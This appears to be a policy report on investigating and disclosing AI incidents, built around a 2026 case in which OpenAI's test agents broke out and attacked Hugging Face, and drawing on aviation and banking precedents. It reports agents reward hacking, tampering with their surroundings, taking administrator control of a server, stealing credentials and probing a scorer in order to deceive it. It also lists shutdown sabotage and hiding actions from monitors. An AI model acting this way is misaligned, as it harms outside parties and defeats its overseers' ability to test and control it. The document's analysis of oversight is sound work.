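The FTC can also demand material from people it does not suspect. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency's investigation covers METR, the evaluator, as well as the two developers. The FTC could ask for documents such as the fuller private report that METR's staff gave to OpenAI, and future investigators may keep this in mind when they decide what to write down.

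On the day the FTC demanded testimony, Anthropic was presenting to investors ahead of its stock market listing. It warned them that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The European Commission has moved more slowly, but with stronger tools. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave its AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of how people use the models. Its further questions in November also covered which models were responsible, according to ECO. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported,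 from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position two days later.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request any information it needs to judge whether a developer complies, and can fine a company for misleading answers. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. A formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel of independent specialists can also start an evaluation. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control.

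The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can get the same access as the company's employees, including to the model's weights and the machines it runs on. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would let the company monitor the evaluators. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and did their analysis on OpenAI's own model.

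The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible test of independence, but it counts against the people with the most experience looking inside these companies.

All this depends on whether the AI Act covers a model in testing, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as the open question in the case. Bloomberg's sources describe a way to avoid the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission probably has clearer authority over GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, than over the research model that accounted for most of the attackers.

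The developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers can read the Commission's file, but other outsiders cannot. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, that company can comment before the Commission closes the case. The regulation does not give victims this right.

Lawsuits take longer but can uncover more. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The case concerns whether OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, so it may not reveal much about the attack in July. But once a judge lets a case proceed, the states can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, a process called discovery. Nonprofits that sue get the same right, but they must first show that the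 law allows them to sue. The District of Columbia allows public-interest groups to sue over deceptive business practices, while California's main law on unfair competition requires that the plaintiff lost money or property. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

| Route | What it can obtain | Main limit | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry by invitation | Whatever the company agrees to share | The company can refuse any question | A report that the company can redact |
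| FTC demand | Documents, testimony and sworn answers | Must concern consumer protection | Usually nothing unless the agency sues or settles |
| EU request and evaluation | Documents, then access up to an employee's level | May not cover models still in testing | Probably a decision with business secrets removed |
| State lawsuit | Documents and testimony relevant to the claim | Slow, and a settlement can end it early | Court filings, some of them sealed |
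| Nonprofit lawsuit | The same, once a judge lets the case proceed | The right to sue at all | Court filings, some of them sealed |

### Investigators who cannot punish

Every authority in the table that can compel answers also investigates whether to penalise someone. The United States separates these two jobs in transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can subpoena witnesses and records and enter crash sites, but it cannot fine anyone or write regulations. It publishes a probable cause and recommendations. Companies and agencies can reject the recommendations, but when the board addresses one to the Department of Transportation, the secretary must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal.

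The board is small, so it relies on the organisations involved in the accident. Under its *party system*, the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and others send technical experts who work under the board's lead investigator. The FAA always takes part in aviation cases. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties help to gather facts and can propose conclusions, but the board writes the analysis alone, and a party may not release information about the investigation without the board's approval. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for releasing information without approval. Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

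Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The board applies this rule to its own findings and its determination of probable cause, but lets courts see the investigators' factual reports. A victim's family can therefore use those facts but must prove fault through its own experts.

Critics usually object that a manufacturer expecting a lawsuit has a reason to steer the investigation it is helping. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the board commissioned from the research institute RAND, raised this conflict of interest.

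Under the NTSB model, OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose logs record the other half of the July attack, would both have been parties to the inquiry. OpenAI would have lost the power to choose the dates or edit the report. Some parts of the model would be harder to copy. Anyone can see a plane wreck, but the evidence of an AI incident is on the developer's servers, so an AI board would need something like the EU's right of access. It would also need a rule for choosing cases, since OpenAI alone has notified dozens of organisations. The NTSB gives up the lead to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. It isn't clear how that rule would apply to an attack by agents that no person directed.

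The US government has already tried a version of the NTSB for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 under an executive order, with part-time members from government and industry and no subpoena power. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's service. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

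The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers stole a crucial digital key and later realised that it lacked evidence for it. Microsoft corrected the statement only after the board asked about it repeatedly. Two months after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem it identified. The board achieved this without the power to compel documents, though Microsoft, as a large government contractor, had strong reasons to cooperate.

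The board's record was otherwise mixed. It never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a software update, although the executive order had made that its first assignment. Its industry members came from companies that competed with the ones under review, and its deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft case. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies. The NTSB exists by statute, so a dismissal letter would not be enough to stop one of its investigations.

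### Learning and blame

People who want to separate investigation from punishment argue mainly that witnesses will be more candid. Somebody at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet in May, and that person will talk more freely to an investigator who cannot use the answers in court. Prosecutors also have a narrower focus, because they must prove that a defendant broke a particular law. Many of the causes in July were legal, such as a test full of impossible tasks and two teams that did not share information.

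The best argument for penalties and lawsuits is that AI developers have less to lose from an accident than pilots do. Pilots are careful whatever the regulator does because they could die in a crash. When OpenAI's models attacked someone else's servers, OpenAI lost mostly research time. A developer that nobody can punish or sue has much less reason to spend money on protecting strangers. Lawsuits also compensate victims, and discovery can turn up documents that no company would hand to a friendly inquiry.

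Most of this conflict goes away if one body works out what went wrong and another enforces the rules. When the NTSB investigates a crash, the FAA can still suspend a licence and the victims' families can still sue. The conflict remains when one official does both jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House unit that is planning a protocol for reporting incidents. A developer that reported to the unit would be giving its account to the head of the agency that is investigating it. The FAA had NASA collect near-miss reports to avoid this problem.

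Ortega's *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* (2025) instead proposes that an agency concerned with national security handle incidents. The proposal borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would have to argue in writing that the model does not endanger national security. After deployment, it would have to report incidents to the agency, which would help change the developer's safety and security procedures. This would supply the follow-up that the OpenAI inquiry lacked. But Ortega designed the regime for deployed models, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened in testing. Because of its security mission, the agency would also probably classify much of what it learned, leaving researchers and customers with less information than the NTSB gives airline passengers.

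### Emergency orders

An investigation takes weeks at best, and a government may want to stop a dangerous model before it knows the cause of an incident. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a company that does not comply. It may first hold a *structured dialogue*, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests the company broke the Act.

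That condition makes the dispute about research relevant here, because if the Act does not cover a model in testing, the developer has not broken it and the Commission cannot issue the urgent order. Taking a model off the market also would not have affected the main model in the July attack, because OpenAI never sold it. In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for significant changes to the draft rules on evaluations and fines. President Trump objects more broadly that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension.

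In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models. The order worked much like an export control, since American export law can treat giving sensitive technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so its American customers also lost access, although the order did not apply to them. This is an argument for deciding in advance what an emergency order can require.

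The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to use that ability after certain incidents. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the triggers, which include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count.

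The order would have to be proportionate. Officials could start by making the company limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability, and require a full shutdown only if the danger called for it. The company would carry out the order itself. It would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would also help any later investigation.

The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new research model would fall outside the bill however capable it was. An order would also have come too late, because most of the agents' activity against Hugging Face had ended by 13 July, a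 week before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Emergency powers are more useful for a model that is still running when somebody discovers the danger.

Defying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily income of a system that only just meets the $500 million annual threshold. A system that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns more than $20 million a day, so its developer could in principle pay the fine and keep the model running, though it would be taking a large risk with the courts and its customers.

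Critics of the bill doubt that the government would use the power well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says officials are very unlikely to act fast enough to stop an intrusion and more likely to misuse the power. The July dates support his point about speed. His objection applies less to the duty to maintain a shutdown ability, since a company that has one can use it without waiting for an order. Thierer also warns that developers might treat the government's requirements as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop there instead of competing to be safer than each other.

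## What to publish after an incident

Investigators with access to a developer soon learn things that its customers, its competitors and even its victims don't know. Officials must then decide whether to publish any of this information, how much detail to give, when to release it, and whether to write about one company or the whole industry. An official could reasonably publish a short notice within days, or nearly everything a year later.

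### The four decisions

Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI describes how the two companies' findings matched in its technical report of 26 August. OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the credentials anyway, but because of the announcement it already knew of an attack that might explain them.

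Publication also lets people check officials' work. Formal public orders are among the few actions by bank supervisors that outsiders can track across the industry, according to Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining*. Much of the rest is private. For example, the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks* (2014) explains that a bank's supervisory rating goes only to its top managers. The usual argument for this secrecy is that banks are more open with examiners who keep their information confidential.

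Readers can check a conclusion only if they can see the evidence, but publishing the evidence may expose other people's data or a usable method of attack.

Early notice helps other possible victims, but early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, mentioned a "pre-release" model. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that this was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. By 31 July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a Thai government notice, warned that the incident had affected more outside services than OpenAI first reported.

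Naming a company lets its customers react and gives its managers a reason to fix the problem. An industry-wide report can describe a shared weakness without punishing whoever admitted to it, which is the idea behind the anonymous yearly summaries in the state reporting laws. *Information Management in Times of Crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2020) describes a similar approach in a banking panic, when New York City's clearinghouse, an association of banks, stopped runs on some members by replacing their individual balance sheets with a combined one.

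### How full disclosure can do harm

The most obvious danger of publishing details is that others could copy the attack. In July, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a JFrog program that OpenAI used to store software packages. Anyone else running that program was exposed to the same attack until JFrog repaired it. OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog on 6 July and later helped test the repairs. Waiting for a repair before publishing removes most of this danger, so the danger is a better reason to delay publication than to keep the details secret permanently.

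A second danger is a run. If an official publishes even a minor fault at a sound bank, frightened depositors can bring it down.

The third danger is that information can destroy insurance, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose that one of ten developers will face a $100 million claim, and nobody knows which. Each would gladly pay $10 million into a common fund that covers the loss. If an official names the company before the developers set up the fund, the other nine have no reason to pay, and the named company bears the full $100 million.

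This *Hirshleifer effect* is clearest when nobody can do anything useful with the information. If the tenth developer could prevent the claim by spending $5 million on repairs, telling that developer would save $95 million. Most safety weaknesses can be repaired in this way. The effect matters more for incidents that have already happened but that nobody has found, because a company can no longer prevent them and may want insurance against the claims.

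### Revealing only part of the truth

Goldstein and Leitner (2013), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, study how much a bank regulator should reveal when disclosure can either prevent insurance or make it possible. In their model, a bank owns an asset whose value the regulator can partly forecast. If the bank ends up with less than a critical amount, it suffers an extra loss, such as having to abandon a profitable project. It can avoid that risk by selling the asset in advance at a fixed price. Investors will pay what they expect the asset to be worth, given what the regulator has published.

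Suppose the critical amount is $100 million, and the forecasts are $120 million for Bank A, $90 million each for Banks B and C, and $60 million for Bank D.

| What the regulator publishes | What investors offer | Banks that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $90m to each bank | None |
| Every forecast | $120m to A, $90m to B and C, $60m to D | A |
| A, B and C pass; D fails | $100m to A, B and C; $60m to D | A, B and C |

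With no information, investors offer every bank the average, which is too little to make any of them safe, while with full information only A can get enough. The best policy groups A with as many weak banks as possible while keeping the group's average at $100 million. Investors don't lose money, since they pay $300 million for three assets worth $300 million together.

If D's forecast were $100 million instead of $60 million, the average of all four would be exactly $100 million. All four banks would then be safe if the regulator published nothing. Publishing every forecast would save only A and D, which is another example of the Hirshleifer effect. In the model, a regulator needs to reveal something only in bad times.

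So far A has accepted $100 million for an asset worth $120 million, which is plausible if it doesn't know its own forecast. Suppose instead that A knows its forecast and has a 30% chance of ending up below the critical amount, which would cost it $50 million. Avoiding that risk is worth $15 million to A, so it will refuse any offer below $105 million. The regulator can now group A with only one of the two $90 million banks, because adding the other would lower the average to $100 million. Goldstein and Leitner find that regulators generally have to disclose more when banks know their own condition.

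The result depends on the regulator choosing its rule before seeing the forecasts and then sticking to it. Otherwise it will be tempted to pass one more weak bank, and investors will stop believing the grades. Regulators try to adjust how much they disclose based on the state of the economy, but Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* says this is hard to do in practice.

Grading AI developers this way would work badly. A pass for B is misleading, and it does no harm only because investors buy at the group's average price. If a careless developer's model breaks into a server, another developer's good test environment does nothing to offset the owner's loss. Pooling might still make sense for an insurer covering several developers' financial losses, but it makes little sense for telling the public which developers are safe.

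### New York's experiment in 1933

Governments have sometimes withheld facts about companies on purpose, and one case allows a fair comparison between withholding and publishing. During the bank panics of the Great Depression, the US government closed the country's banks from 6 to 9 March 1933 and promised that only solvent ones would reopen. It also let them skip the balance sheets due that month, which banks normally had to print in local newspapers. The regulator of national (federally chartered) banks then required publication again, but New York's regulator of state-chartered banks thought depositors were still "panic-stricken" and suspended the reports until 1935.

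Households in the same state could therefore look up the finances of one kind of bank but not the other. Anderson and Copeland recovered the missing figures from a directory that Rand McNally sold to bankers, which ordinary depositors did not use. They excluded New York City, Albany and Buffalo, where banks had a different business, which left 771 banks in mid-1931 and 661 by mid-1933. They then compared changes in deposits at state and national banks, so that anything affecting both equally would cancel out.

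Deposits at the two kinds of bank had moved together until the end of 1932. Both lost deposits in 1933, but state banks lost fewer, and ended up with about 3.4% to 4.4% more than if they had followed the national banks. In 1934 the difference was no longer statistically significant, although the state was still suppressing its reports. Federal deposit insurance had started that year, so most depositors outside the big cities had little reason to care about their bank's balance sheet. Anderson and Copeland ran the same comparison in New Jersey, which had similar banks but no such secrecy, and found no significant difference in either year. This makes it less likely that other federal reforms explain the result.

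The comparison cannot show how much money New York's policy kept in the banking system, because some of the state banks' advantage may have come from deposits that moved from national banks. It also doesn't show that the depositors who stayed were right to do so.

Secrecy helped in this crisis, but that doesn't contradict Goldstein and Leitner, because the bank holiday had already sorted the banks. Reopening showed which banks had passed, and New York then held back the details that would have let depositors rank those banks. This is close to the third policy in the table. Without the government's promise about solvency, secrecy might have made things worse.

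The most useful finding for AI is that the effect ended in 1934. Secrecy about banks is useful while people could lose money by being the last to withdraw. An AI developer's customers do not face that risk, so the fear of a run is a poor reason to keep an AI incident quiet.

### Publishing enforcement orders

Since 1966, American bank regulators have been able to issue formal orders that force a bank to fix bad management or weak finances. For more than 20 years they mostly kept these orders private. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, proposed publishing them. Banks said publication would cause runs. The corporation received 768 letters, of which 57 were in favour, and the proposal stalled. Congress required publication in August 1989, after many savings and loan associations had failed.

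In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) studied what changed after a 1989 law required bank regulators to publish their orders. They needed to find earlier orders that regulators had never published. The law also required regulators to announce the end of an order, so when they lifted an old secret order after 1989, the notice revealed the bank's name and the original date. Orders that began and ended before the law took effect are missing, so an early draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), went back only four years before the law.

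After a 1989 law made bank regulators' orders public, regulators issued more of them, acted sooner, and relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could see. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, which summarizes an intermediate version of the study, compares banks at the 75th and 25th percentiles for bad loans. Before the law, the bank with more bad loans was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order, and afterwards it was 1.75 times as likely. Regulators also acted 31% faster in counties with higher newspaper circulation. The law made many other changes, but those applied regardless of a county's newspaper circulation, which suggests that publicity was at least part of the cause.

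The law made the orders harder to use without making regulators publish much more evidence. The orders grew 46% longer, contained more boilerplate, and required an extra five and a half years of education to understand. The Minneapolis Fed's *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* points out that the public sees only the final order, not the examiners' findings behind it.

Publishing orders hurt the banks, though not always for long. The 2019 draft of *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, by Kleymenova and Tomy, reports that deposits fell by 3.2% to 7% after an order, compared with the years when orders were secret. Most of the money went to nearby banks and came back once the order ended. In the version that Chicago Booth summarises, banks under published orders improved their capital but were 36% to 45% more likely to fail, and those that failed did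 so nearly nine months earlier. Publicity may have caused the failure of banks that could have recovered, or it may have closed some hopeless banks before they lost more money.

For AI, the change in how regulators behave matters more than the change in how banks behave. Officials who expect journalists to judge their decisions will tend to act on problems that journalists can see. At AI developers, those are mostly things chatbots say to customers, while the worst incidents of 2026 happened in internal tests. A duty to publish enforcement orders could therefore lead officials to focus on less serious problems, unless they also publish what they find inside the company.

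### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, and seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of the bank. Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, wrote in a covering letter that the bank's managers and board had failed at basic risk management, and that the Fed's supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The Fed released more than two dozen confidential documents with the review, including examination results and warnings to the bank, according to its announcement.

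The Fed hardly ever releases such material. Barr told senators that the release was justified because the bank was already in resolution, the official process for winding up a failed bank, and because its disorderly failure threatened the wider system (quoted in Reg Report's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday*, 2023). By then, publication could no longer cause a run on the bank. A frontier developer will usually still be in business after an incident and have secrets that its competitors would like, so officials can't follow the Fed's example in full.

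Still, the documents let outsiders challenge the Fed's account. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from a centre-right think tank, accepted the review's findings about managers and supervisors but rejected its third cause, a loosening of the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. It instead blamed inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions, an explanation that an institution reviewing itself is unlikely to dwell on. In *Initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank*, Bowman (2026) announced the first results of an outside review in September 2026, more than three years after calling for one. The Fed's quick self-review was useful in the meantime, as long as readers did not treat it as final.

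### What OpenAI published and left out

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 is also a self-review, and it is frank on several points. According to the report, the first warning sign came on 8 May, when an agent that had been given an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through OpenAI's package server to reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to the hacking test, saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. When the tests resumed in July, staff had known for two days that agents had taken administrator control of the server.

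The report also covers how training had shaped the agents, which Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack had sometimes earned rewards in training for cheating and for tampering with its surroundings, and that tampering became more common as training went on. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

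OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents or answer Forlini's question about them. It quoted almost none of the agents' messages, and illustrated one kind of message with an invented example. It called one affected company "Organization 1" instead of naming it. It left its handling of early warnings about model behaviour to a separate review, so its account doesn't explain why the leaders of the July response didn't know what colleagues had seen in May. Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, was a few pages shorter and more technical, with lines of code and evidence from its systems.

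On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full records of what the agents did, so that the whole research community could study them (The Indian Express' *Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI after AI agent-driven cyber attack*). OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report. Jacobs (2026) notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that full records would probably expose how OpenAI's models behave with their safeguards loosened. They would also contain working attacks and some of Hugging Face's private data, so Hugging Face itself might regret an unedited release.

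Outsiders made good use of the details that were published. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings on the day the report came out. Two weeks later, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after staff detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). That criticism would have been much harder to make if the company's statement had left out the dates.

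The most important correction also required private access. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who had read the agents' reasoning, told Fortune that the agents could already produce an answer to any task and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could convince it that they had found the answers honestly. OpenAI's account would lead readers to look for a better way to hide the answers, but Wijk and colleagues' account suggests that the agents had learned to deceive whatever was grading them.

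### Sorting the facts

For each fact about an AI incident, officials could ask whether it would help readers protect themselves or check the company, whether it would help an attacker, and whether it will become less useful to attackers over time.

| Fact | Who should see it, and when | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| That the incident happened, whose model was involved, what kinds of system it reached, and what the company doesn't yet know | Everyone, within days | Others can search their own logs and change passwords |
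| Whether a model already on sale took part | Everyone, within days | Customers may be exposed to the same behaviour |
| Missed warnings, causes, repairs, and the agents' instructions | Everyone, within about 60 days | Outsiders can judge the company and challenge its explanation |
| How many test runs the company searched, and how many attempts its barriers blocked | Everyone, within about 60 days | Readers can tell a rare event from a common one |
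| How the break-in worked | Everyone, once the software's makers have repaired it | The danger of imitation falls sharply after a repair |
| Complete transcripts and attack code | Officials and approved researchers | They contain other people's data and usable weapons |
| Names of victims who want privacy, and staff interviews | Officials only | Victims did nothing wrong, and staff will speak more openly |

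The 60-day limit is realistic. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first announcement, and the Fed published its report 49 days after the bank failed. Officials should set the date in advance, because a company that controls the timing can wait until people have lost interest. If a software maker is slow to fix a flaw, only the description of the attack should be delayed.

Developers will object most to publishing the missed warnings. Lawyers may tell staff to stop writing such warnings down, which would make the next incident harder to investigate. Officials can reduce that risk by leaving out employees' names when they publish what the company knew and decided. Omitting the warnings would do more harm, because they are often the best evidence of whether a company could have prevented the incident.

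Whether to publish the agents' instructions is harder to decide, because a prompt might help somebody set up a similar attack. But Forlini notes that the hacking test comes with standard templates, which companies can use as they are or adapt. Publishing OpenAI's version would therefore reveal little, and it would help outsiders judge how far the agents had gone beyond what OpenAI asked of them.

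Keeping the complete transcripts from the public may prevent an unapproved researcher from noticing an important detail. Officials should therefore approve researchers who disagree with the company, and release edited samples of the transcripts that they, not the company, have picked at random.

The public account of an incident should name the company whenever an outsider was harmed. Near misses are better suited to an industry-wide report, because they are mainly useful as warnings to other developers and publicity would discourage companies from admitting them. When an incident involves a flaw in shared software, like the one in JFrog's program, the software maker should warn everyone who runs it, and the developer should still account publicly for what its agents did.

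Officials should publish a list of the kinds of material they withheld, with a reason for each. Readers can then ask for something specific, and a court or legislature can judge whether the reasons still apply.

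## What the bank stress tests of 2009 to 2011 show about public audits

Besides reporting on a past failure, officials can examine how well a company would survive the next one. Bank supervisors do this with stress tests, which estimate whether each bank's capital would cover its losses in a severe recession. Capital is funding from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

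In 2009, during a financial panic, American officials published stress test results for each of the country's largest banks, and the panic eased. European officials published their own stress test results in 2010 and 2011, but they passed some banks that needed rescuing within months.

### How the American test worked

The US government announced the test on 10 February 2009, and three banking agencies ran it as the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, or SCAP. It covered the 19 largest bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held two-thirds of American banking assets. The agencies worked as follows:

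1. They wrote one bad scenario for everyone. The economy would shrink by 3.3% in 2009 and stay flat in 2010, house prices would fall another 22%, and unemployment would rise to 8.9%.
2. Each bank estimated its losses over two years, starting from ranges that the agencies supplied. For credit cards the range was 18% to 20% of the money lent. A bank could depart from a range if it had evidence.
3. Supervisors challenged these estimates, compared the banks with each other, and produced their own figures. More than 150 specialists took part, according to Bernanke (2009), in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*.
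4. They set a target. After two years of the bad scenario, each bank had to have core ("Tier 1") capital worth at least 6% of its assets, and common equity, the part that absorbs losses first, worth at least 4%. The agencies weighted assets by risk, so a business loan counted for more than a government bond.
5. They published their method on 24 April and the results for each bank on 7 May.
6. A bank below the target had 30 days to write a plan for raising capital and six months to carry it out.
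7. A bank that could not find private investors could apply to the Treasury for the money. This was the *backstop*, a public promise to cover whatever private money did not.

For example, Regions Financial, an Alabama bank, had $7.6 billion of common equity and faced $9.2 billion of hypothetical losses, partly offset by $3.3 billion of income and reserves. That would leave $1.7 billion. Its target was 4% of $116.3 billion, or about $4.7 billion, so it was roughly $3 billion short. The official figure, which also allowed for taxes and dividends, was $2.9 billion.

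The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put the 19 companies' combined hypothetical losses at $599 billion. The loss rate on loans was 9.1%, higher than American banks had suffered in any two years since 1921, including the Depression. Ten companies were short of capital, by a combined $185 billion at the end of 2008. The published requirement was only $74.6 billion because the Fed deducted what they had earned, raised or arranged since then. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of the deduction, much of it from a plan to swap preferred shares, a weaker kind of capital, for common equity. Such a swap strengthens a bank's defences but brings in no new cash.

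The ten companies met the deadline as a group. By November they had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to a notice circulated by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009).

### What investors already knew

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, asked whether the test had given investors any new information. They used data from the year before the crisis to estimate how each bank's share price normally moved with an index of financial shares. They then subtracted the predicted movement from the actual movement around each of four announcements. The difference, called the *abnormal return*, probably reflects news about the bank itself.

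The table compares the banks that turned out to be short of capital with the rest. Each range runs between two averages, one that counts every bank equally and one that gives larger banks more weight. The figures cover three trading days and exclude GMAC, which had no publicly traded shares.

| Event in 2009 | Banks short of capital | Banks with enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February: test announced | −1.2% to +1.2% | −1.3% to −0.4% |
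| 23–25 February: officials explain how they will use the results | +16.8% to +24.6% | −0.1% to +1.9% |
| 24 April: method published | −3.9% to +2.4% | +0.5% to +3.2% |
| 7 May: results published | +10.1% to +12.8% | −2.2% to +3.1% |

Investors had mostly worked out which banks were weak before officials named any. The share prices of weak banks and other banks started to diverge around 10 January, a month before the government announced the test. In late February, shares in the weak banks jumped on news that mattered only to them.

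Investors had not worked out how weak each bank was. The published gap of $75 billion was well below the $100 billion to $200 billion that analysts expected, which probably explains why shares in banks with bad results rose. Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's February jump in share price to estimate the gap that investors expected at that bank. Among banks with similar jumps, a capital gap larger by 1% of the bank's assets went with a return about 1.1 percentage points lower in May. Without the adjustment for expectations, they found no significant relationship between the gap and the return.

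This evidence is useful but limited. It covers 18 banks, the effect of a bank's own gap is small next to the general rise in May, and the February jump is an indirect measure of what investors expected. All three researchers also worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. The journal version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), has the same main findings.

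*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan 2011), a summary for general readers, concludes that banks are neither "black boxes" nor "open books". Outsiders can rank them fairly well but need a supervisor's access to measure them. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that later American tests moved prices less than the first.

### How the European tests went wrong

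The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which coordinated the EU's national supervisors, tested 22 large banks in 2009 and kept the individual results private. It ran a much wider test in 2010 and published the results. The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced it in 2011 and repeated the exercise.

| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 19 | 91 | 90 |
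| Bad scenario | Economy shrinks 3.3%, then stays flat | Euro-area economy shrinks 0.2%, then 0.6% | Economy ends up 4 points smaller than forecast |
| Pass mark | 6% Tier 1 capital and 4% common equity | 6% Tier 1 capital | 5% core Tier 1, a stricter kind of capital |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Combined shortfall | $74.6bn | €3.5bn | €2.5bn |

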